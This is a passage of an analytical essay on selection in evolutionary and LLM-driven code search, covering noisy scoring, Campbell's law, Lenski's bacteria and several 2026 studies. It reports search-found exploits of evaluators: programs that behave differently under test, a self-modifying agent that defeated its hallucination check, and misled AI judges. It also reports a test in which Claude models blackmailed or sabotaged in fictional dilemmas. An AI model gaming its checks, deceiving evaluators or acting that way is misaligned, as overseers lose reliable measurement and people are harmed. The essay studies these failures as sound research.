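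With both changes, the scaffold selected through independent sampling beat all the earlier winners, so better measurement made selection work. But that scaffold only did about as well as majority voting with ten answers, which takes a few lines of code.

Running time is another noisy score, because a program's speed depends on what else the computer is doing. In their search for least-squares code, Pirazzini and Lange ran each candidate several times and timed the starting program again alongside it, so that a busy machine would slow both. Each candidate's score was the median ratio of the two times. Using the fastest run, a common choice for timing, could have rewarded a lucky one, because some of these algorithms make random choices. They also kept separate problems for a final test.

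Comparisons between search methods are also noisy. According to *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), researchers usually rank methods after running each of them once, or at most three times.

### Campbell's law

Repeated tests can't remove an error that is the same each time. If b is the amount by which a flaw in the evaluator always raises or lowers a candidate's score, then

x = q + b + e

Averaging many tests shrinks e but leaves b untouched, and selection favors a high b as much as a high q.

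Campbell met this problem when he studied how governments evaluate social programmes. His law, set out in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979), is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

One of Campbell's examples comes from Texarkana, where schools paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by saying the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but not once the score became the goal.

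In Campbell's theory of discovery, a test decides what survives, so the survivors carry information about that test. If the test is a scoring program, that includes information about its bugs. The theory therefore explains gains in knowledge about the world only if the test's results continue to depend on the world.

Natural selection keeps pain a fairly good guide to injury in animals, because an animal that feels no pain when it burns itself is more likely to die. Nothing inside an ordinary evolutionary search tests the evaluator in this way, so someone outside the search has to compare the winners with what was wanted and change the evaluator if they don't match.

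Campbell's examples involve people who know what the indicator rewards, but a search can corrupt a score without anyone trying to. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw that is worth more points than any real improvement. A search through 50 candidates has about a 5% chance of including one that does, and a search through 5,000 has over a 99% chance. Enlarging the search can therefore make an exploit almost certain to win, while it worsens the noise problem only gradually.

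### Cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who had evolved programs and simulated creatures, and it cites Campbell's law. In one of them, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. He solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

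Correcting a scoring rule can open another loophole. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and at first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how high the creature's lowest block rose. The search produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which scored nearly ten times better without jumping, by toppling over and swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

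GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, had similar problems. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another, the evaluator compared each program's output with target files. After one program deleted the files, every program got a perfect score, so selection could no longer favor better programs.

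Holding back some test cases doesn't help if they share a flaw with the cases used for selection. In one experiment, neural networks had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always presented the two alternately, so the networks that won simply switched between eating and not eating, and ignored the objects. They would have passed any number of new tests in the same alternating order. Randomising the order fixed this.

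In the most worrying case, programs behaved differently during the test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same kind of inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to speed up only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the normal environment along each line of descent. None of these programs could reason about tests. Selection was enough to produce what looks like deception, because it removed the programs that copied quickly in the test and kept those that didn't.

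These anecdotes can't show how often selection goes wrong, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. In most cases the researchers found the flaw, fixed it and got what they wanted. But they found it by watching what the winners did, or by suspecting a score that was too good.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine", an AI system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system starts with an archive containing one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that directs it. In each round, an agent from the archive reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement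 and edits its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The original agent solved 20% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. To limit noise, the system tested each agent on 10 tasks, gave agents that passed another 50, and tested the strongest SWE-bench agents on 200.

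The researchers also tried the winners in conditions that the search had not used:

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The first three rows are good evidence that selection kept real improvements. This is plausible because the changes included a tool for editing single passages instead of whole files and a routine for trying a task several times and picking the best attempt, which should both help with most programming. The last row shows a much smaller gain, so how far an improvement carries over seems to depend on which test was used to select it.

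In a separate experiment, the researchers used the same system to reduce hallucination, in which a language model makes things up. The search found a way to score well by defeating the check for hallucinations instead of reducing them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the resulting faults worse over generations.

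### Cases from 2026

This problem persists with language models, even though they can often identify what a task is meant to achieve. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examines 600 runs of three code-evolution methods on five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The winning program scheduled only three of them, which gave it a score five times as high as that of the best program from independent sampling.

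Selection then spread the exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. When the researchers ran the leading programs again and counted only those that scheduled every transaction, the method that had been five times as good as independent sampling was 2% better. Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that failed at the task. On the two geometry tasks, where the evaluator checked each solution's validity, the researchers found no such exploits.

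Another of their tasks, planning how to send data across a network cheaply, had a subtler flaw. The evaluator calculated costs from network data that the program supplied, so a program could make its plan look cheap by reporting low prices. Its plan still delivered all the data, and rerunning it gave the same low cost. The researchers caught the false prices only by comparing the program's network data with the real network's.

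An exploit can also replace a better candidate. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The evaluator didn't check that programs stayed within the memory limit, and the search found one that exceeded it. The researchers fixed the evaluator, but a later run produced another high score by breaking an unenforced rule. They rejected that program and reported one from about 190 rounds earlier, which the search had discarded.

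Evaluators that are AI models have different weaknesses. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes an evolutionary search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored each answer by how likely it was to be unsafe. The search found prompts so strange that the second model scored safe answers as unsafe, and these useless prompts filled the archive. The second model may well have been accurate on ordinary text, but selection moved the search towards text on which it was wrong. A judge that compared answers with each other was harder to fool.

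Engineers now try to catch exploits before they spread. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system in which a second AI agent reads each program that passes the evaluator, and programs it flags can't become parents. AlphaEvolve's users had an AI critic that looked for common loopholes before a search began. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that the critic was useful, but exploits remained common. One user found that a program had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant.

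An AI inspector is another vicarious selector, and programs may exploit it too. Dharna and colleagues describe a case where one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that described the puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second labelled them accordingly. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

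### What understanding adds

Most of these exploits could be found without understanding how the winning program worked. Counting the scheduled transactions was enough, and Oved and colleagues point out that recording this number for each candidate would have made their repeat runs unnecessary. This supports the builders of code-evolution systems, who want people to understand the test rather than every candidate. But someone had to think of counting transactions, and in the network task someone had to work out where the low costs came from. An engineer who understands why a candidate scores well can see which check is missing.

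It may also help to build understanding into the product. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Their main test placed the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples, measured here in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes:

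| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

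The last set is the least like the test, because a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Yet it matched the result of 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test. In a separate automated audit of many other kinds of behaviour, training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best overall.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour carries over further than demonstrating the behaviour. The results fit this, but the advice examples differed from the others in the situations they covered as well as in their reasons, and either difference could explain the better audit. One comparison does isolate the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave,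 misbehaviour rose to 19%. This is strong evidence that the content of the answers matters, but the figure comes from the original test, not the audit. It also isn't clear whether the model understands the reasons or has only learned to produce them.

This was gradient training, not selection of the best from many variants, so the results bear on evolutionary search only by analogy. The closest parallel is probably that the test, which had been a useful indicator of how the model behaved elsewhere, became a worse one when improving the test result became the goal, as Campbell's law predicts. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. An engineer who selects programs by one test has the same reason to keep a different test out of the search.

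### When selection alone is enough

People can rely on selection without understanding the winner if the evaluator checks exactly the property they need in every case where they need it, as the cap set evaluator did. Most evaluators check only a sample of cases, so the result depends on how the engineer chose the sample.

Suppose a program passes all of n new tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so after 300 passes the engineer can be 95% confident that the program fails less than 1% of the time. If the engineer wrote 50 programs in advance, ran them all on the same 300 tests and picked one that passed everything, the limit rises to about 2.3%, because any of the 50 could have passed by luck. This calculation doesn't hold in an evolutionary search, because later programs build on those that did well on the same tests.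 The engineer therefore needs tests that played no part in the search, and can use them only once, because if the winner fails and the search continues with that knowledge, the tests have influenced the search.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the cases the program will handle in use, and that a pass means the program did what people wanted. The failure of the second assumption was enough to produce GenProg's empty list and the schedule with three transactions. The calculation also requires that the program cannot alter the evaluator or behave differently during tests.

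A sorting program can satisfy all these conditions. The evaluator can generate new lists of the kind the program will sort, run the program where it can't reach the answers, and check that the output is in order and contains exactly the original items. If the program passes enough of these tests, people have good reason to use it without reading its code. But engineers don't know how to draw a fair sample of cases or write a complete check for an AI agent that will act in situations nobody has listed. Different motives can also produce the same behaviour in every test they run.

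## Can the product of a search be predicted?

Before a search starts, an engineer might want to predict what score it will reach, which program it will find, and how that program will behave on inputs outside the test. An accurate prediction of one may not help predict the others.

Suppose each trial has a 1% chance of producing a program that passes the test, and the search stops at its first success. The chance that 300 independent trials are enough is

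1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so the engineer can be fairly confident of getting a program that passes. But suppose 20 different programs would pass, and the search is equally likely to find any of them. Two successful runs then find the same program only 5% of the time. In general, if p₁ is the chance that a successful run ends with the first program, p₂ the chance that it ends with the second, and so on, the chance that two runs agree is

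p₁² + p₂² + … + p₂₀²

With equal chances, this is 20 × (1/20)² = 0.05.

If only 12 of the 20 programs also work on the inputs that users will give them, a successful run has a 60% chance of producing a program that people can rely on. Those 12 might look nothing alike and still give identical answers, as different sorting programs do, so behaviour can be predictable even when the program isn't. Conversely, after the search, the engineer has the program and its score but may still not know what the program will do with a new input.

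### Replaying a breakthrough

*Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. He thought any replay would lead evolution "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". Researchers can't rerun the history of life, but they can repeat any step of a code-evolution run if they save every prompt.

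*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* uses EvoTrace, a set of records from 121 runs. The runs covered four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five language models and 16 tasks (six mathematical and ten from programming contests). Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together they produced 10,672 different programs.

The researchers chose 36 breakthroughs, points at which a run had found a new best program, and sent the saved prompt for each to a language model ten more times. In the median case, every new program ran and the evaluator accepted it, but none matched the original. The new programs reached a median of 76% of the original's score.

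The researchers conclude that the gain in score is "broadly reproducible" even though the program is not. The claim about the program is well supported, but the claim about the gain doesn't follow from the figure. Suppose a breakthrough raised the best score from 90 to 100. A replay that scores 76 reaches 76% of the new score but reproduces none of the gain, because it is worse than the program it was supposed to improve. To know whether the breakthroughs were repeatable, one would have to count how many replays beat the previous best.

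The test for a matching program is also very strict. It compares the two texts character by character, so programs that differ only in a comment or variable name count as different. Some of the replays that failed it may have used the same method as the original.

Repeating a whole search also differs from repeating one step, because later rounds can make up for an unlucky one. *ReVEL* (2026) uses a language model to evolve problem-solving rules, including rules for packing boxes. Over ten independent runs on the packing problem, the standard deviation of the final result was at most 0.16 percentage points. Chance mostly affected how each run reached its result, rather than how good the result was. The spread also depends on the search method. *TurboEvolve* (2026) compares a new system with OpenEvolve, giving each five runs per task and the same budget. The new system's scores varied less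 on most of the eight tasks.

One reason scores agree is that the search space often sets a ceiling on them. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by making problems artificially harder. When they capped each circle's radius at 0.1 in the packing problem, ShinkaEvolve and both of their simple methods reached the same total, 2.514, compared with about 2.64 for good solutions without the cap. In another problem, which asks for a function made of flat steps, they allowed only ten steps, and all three methods again reached the same value. An engineer who knew the ceiling could predict the score without knowing anything about the winning program, but engineers usually find the ceiling by running the search.

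### What happens between the first program and the last

Most of the programs in EvoTrace contributed nothing to the final best program of their run. In the median run, six steps led from the starting program to the final best one on the mathematical tasks, and four on the contest problems. Each step is one draw from many possible replies, so the final program is understandably hard to predict.

The changes themselves are more repetitive. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, the model changed a program's cooling rate, which controls how quickly a search stops accepting worse solutions, from 0.99992 to 0.99988. It restored the old value within five rounds, deleted it again and later brought it back.

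(The 30% may overstate exact repetition. The main text describes the returning lines as identical, but an appendix says the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing.)

A search that returns to old material resembles a bank-card thief who forgets which codes have failed. The comparison is imperfect because a code that failed once will fail again, whereas a line that harmed one program may help after the rest of the program has changed. Still, a search that often returns to old material has fewer possible endings than its number of trials suggests.

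A language model also sorted the changes into nine types. The most common type was adjusting numbers, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were about 1.6 times as high for changes that made the code more efficient, and almost 1.6 times as high for those that replaced a central part of the algorithm. Adding or removing an outside software library had the largest odds ratio, 3.6, but this estimate is based on only 104 changes, and this was the only type for which the model's labels poorly matched a human checker's.

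Because so much of the work is adjusting numbers, the researchers asked whether an ordinary tuner could do it instead. They took 36 programs from partway through runs on the mathematical tasks and kept their structure fixed. For each program, the tuner tried 24 combinations of values for a few of its numbers (a median of six), using earlier scores to choose later combinations. This improved 22 of the programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse.

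For 15 of the programs, the researchers also compared the tuned version with the best program from the whole run. Tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. The largest difference came on a problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The full run reached a score of 0.521, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

So on these tasks an engineer could stop a run halfway, use 24 tests for tuning, and get a reasonable idea of what the rest of the run would achieve. The estimate would be rough, as the triangle problem shows, and 15 programs is a small sample. The method also works only after the search has found a good structure, and nothing in the experiment helps predict which structure that will be.

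### Scores on new inputs

The contest problems can test the third kind of prediction because AtCoder, the Japanese site that ran the contests, judges programs on private test cases. EvoTrace took the program with the best public score from each run and scored it on the private cases. It counts a framework as overfitted on a problem if the public score rose during the search while the private result got worse.

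By the researchers' count, two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored. EvoX and OpenEvolve had the most cases, with three each. EvoX lost 1, 3 and 45 points on AtCoder's rating scale, while OpenEvolve lost 16, 69 and 1,995. ShinkaEvolve overfitted on only two problems but lost 1,610 points on one of them. The table shows the change in private rating on the four problems with the most striking results.

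| Contest problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2,194 |
| AHC024 | 0 | Not scored | +1,606 | −1,610 |
| AHC027 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| AHC046 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

On AHC024, two frameworks improved their public scores, but on the private cases one gained about as much as the other lost. No one could have predicted this from the public scores alone. The researchers found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the framework did, which fits the results on AHC027, where three of the four frameworks got worse. But each figure comes from so few runs that it is hard to separate the effect of the framework from luck.

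An engineer who knows how noisy the scores are can allow for luck in the test. But noise alone probably doesn't explain a loss of 1,995 points. More likely, the program's method suited the public cases but not the private ones. The engineer would need to know how the cases differ or how the program works to foresee that.

### Would more direction make the result predictable?

Undirected variation can lead to a completely predictable result, so the blindness of a search does not by itself explain why its product is hard to predict. In the search for a hidden string of 100 bits, random mutation takes a different route every time but always arrives at the same string, because only one string has the top score and every corrected bit raises the score. A scan through a list in a fixed order is also undirected, and anyone who knows the list and the scores can work out in advance where it will stop.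 Runs end in different places when there are several good places to end up and chance influences which one the search reaches.

Direction might still make some of those endings more likely. The circle-packing test by Gideoni and colleagues suggests this, since ShinkaEvolve succeeded in one of three runs without expert hints and in all three with them, but the difference could easily be luck. If the hints had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would still be a one-in-five chance that all three runs with hints were among those four.

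The same hints didn't help other methods. When the researchers gave ShinkaEvolve's prompt to independent sampling, its best total fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and for their sequential method it fell from 2.636 to 2.621. They suspect that someone wrote the hints after watching the mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make, so the hints don't help a method that makes different ones. The differences are small and could be due to chance. But if the explanation is right, guidance that makes one search reliable may not do the same for another.

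### Lenski's bacteria

The longest test of whether undirected variation gives repeatable results comes from biology. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in separate flasks. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, which takes six or seven generations. They also regularly freeze samples, which they can later revive and let evolve again. The experiment had reached 82,000 generations by the time it returned to Michigan State University after three years in Texas, according to the university's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

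Fitness, here meaning growth rate in competition with another strain, rose in all 12 populations. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) reports that a typical population gained about 70% over 50,000 generations, and that two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent.

Even the rate of improvement is fairly predictable. If t is the number of generations and w is average fitness relative to the ancestor, this curve fits the first 50,000 generations well:

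w = (1 + 0.00515 × t)⁰·⁰⁹⁵

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested the curve against the next 10,000 generations, using the nine populations that could still be measured in the standard way. The curve predicted a fitness gain of 1.7%, and the bacteria gained 2.7%, a difference that chance could explain. A rival curve, on which fitness levels off, predicted a gain of only 0.5%, which was clearly too low.

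The mutations behind these gains were only partly predictable. In populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the protein-changing mutations were in just 2% of the protein-coding genes, but two populations hardly ever had exactly the same mutation. A biologist who had studied a few of the populations could therefore make a good guess about which genes would change in another, but not about the exact changes.

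One event could not be predicted at all from the fitness curves. The liquid contains about 12 times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to do so, and their numbers later rose enough to make the liquid visibly cloudier. None of the other 11 populations had done so after 66,000 generations.

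Lenski's group used the frozen samples to test whether the ability to use citrate could have evolved at any time. According to the abstract reproduced in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*, they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples sometimes evolved the ability again. The group concluded that it depended on that population's history.

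Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. They inserted a copy of the first necessary mutation, which switches on a gene for taking up citrate, into bacteria from different stages. In the original ancestor, it seemed to raise fitness by about 1%, too little to compete with the much better mutations available early on. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of these it cut fitness by more than 20%. Bacteria with this mutation could survive long enough to improve on it only after further mutations had removed the harm and the competition had slowed down.

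In this experiment, the researchers chose the change and inserted it themselves, but its effect still ranged from a small benefit to a severe handicap, depending on the mutations each strain had already accumulated. Someone who edits a program that has been evolving for hundreds of rounds may also find it hard to predict what a deliberate edit will do.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether history was so important. In several independent experiments, they obtained citrate-using bacteria within 12 to 100 generations by giving a different strain only citrate to live on. They also obtained them within a week or two in a mixture like Lenski's, by moving the bacteria to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day. This gave any cell that could use a little citrate more time to benefit from it. They add that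 Lenski's strain has a defect in a second gene that bacteria need to grow well on citrate. They think the bacteria in all 12 flasks would probably have evolved the ability quickly if Lenski had used the other strain.

Their results weaken the idea that undirected variation made the outcome unpredictable. Mutations were undirected both in their experiments and in Lenski's, but the ability to use citrate appeared repeatedly within weeks with their strain and test, and only once in decades with Lenski's. Someone trying to predict the result would have learned more from the starting point and the selection than from knowing that the mutations were blind. The results don't show that history was irrelevant in Lenski's flasks, where the strain and daily routine were different and Leon and colleagues measured history's effect.

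### The generator's habits

Code evolution differs from Lenski's experiment in that a language model writes the variants, and the model is more likely to write some programs than others. This bias could make the product easier to predict than the product of random mutation, simply because the model keeps writing the same kinds of program.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured these preferences by removing selection. They asked a language model to change a short program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid change. The programs steered an agent around a grid. They were written in a small language with commands such as "turn left" and conditions such as "is there a wall ahead?". The researchers counted the different programs and the different skeletons, where a skeleton is a program's arrangement of conditions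 and loops without details such as left or right. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code.

Random mutation visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain of 300 steps. The language model's median chain visited about ten skeletons. Of its 150 chains, 87% visited fewer than 20, and some ended up alternating between two programs.

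The model had no task or scores to direct it, so this sameness comes from its habits, which are a bias but not one aimed at better solutions. But an engineer who wants the model's knowledge of a task has to take its habits too, and the tendency of strong models to stay close to good candidates may narrow the search further.

Suppose again that 20 programs pass the test, but the model's biases lead 90% of successful runs to one of them and the rest are spread evenly over the other 19. By the formula for agreement between runs, two successful runs now agree 81% of the time instead of 5%. The engineer can predict the program quite well, but this helps only if the favored program works. If it is one of the eight that fail on new inputs, the share of successful runs that produce a failing program rises from 40% to more than 90%. Repeating the search won't reveal the problem, and the engineer might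 even take the agreement between runs as a sign that the program is right.

Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of their prompts 30 times each and got very consistent results. Asking for a program with "a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons per chain, while asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. That difference is perhaps to be expected, but some of the 50 prompts they tried seemed to mean nearly the same thing and gave very different results. The researchers could not tell from a prompt's wording what effect it would have.

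The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning kept finding new ones almost to the end, reaching up to 225 skeletons. The researchers ran each model only once per prompt, and none of the seven models is among the strongest available now. Both models they tested with and without reasoning explored more with it, so the problem may be smaller with newer systems. It may also be smaller in ordinary programming languages, which offer more ways to write the same thing.

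Even the format of the reply can change a model's habits. On one contest problem in EvoTrace, when the model DeepSeek Reasoner wrote only its edits, 20% of the changed code was lines that the search had deleted and that came back with different numbers. When the same model rewrote the whole program each time, the share was 2%.

Selection may push a search away from the forms the model tends to produce, but Gurkan and colleagues didn't test this. Engineers can also change how they describe the task, since vague descriptions led to rarer ideas in the experiment by Xu, Zou and colleagues. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running the model without selection before a search, to find a prompt that keeps producing new forms. An engineer could run this test in an afternoon and learn which kinds of program the model tends to write. The test wouldn't explain why the model writes them, so the engineer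 would have to repeat it after any change to the model or the prompt.
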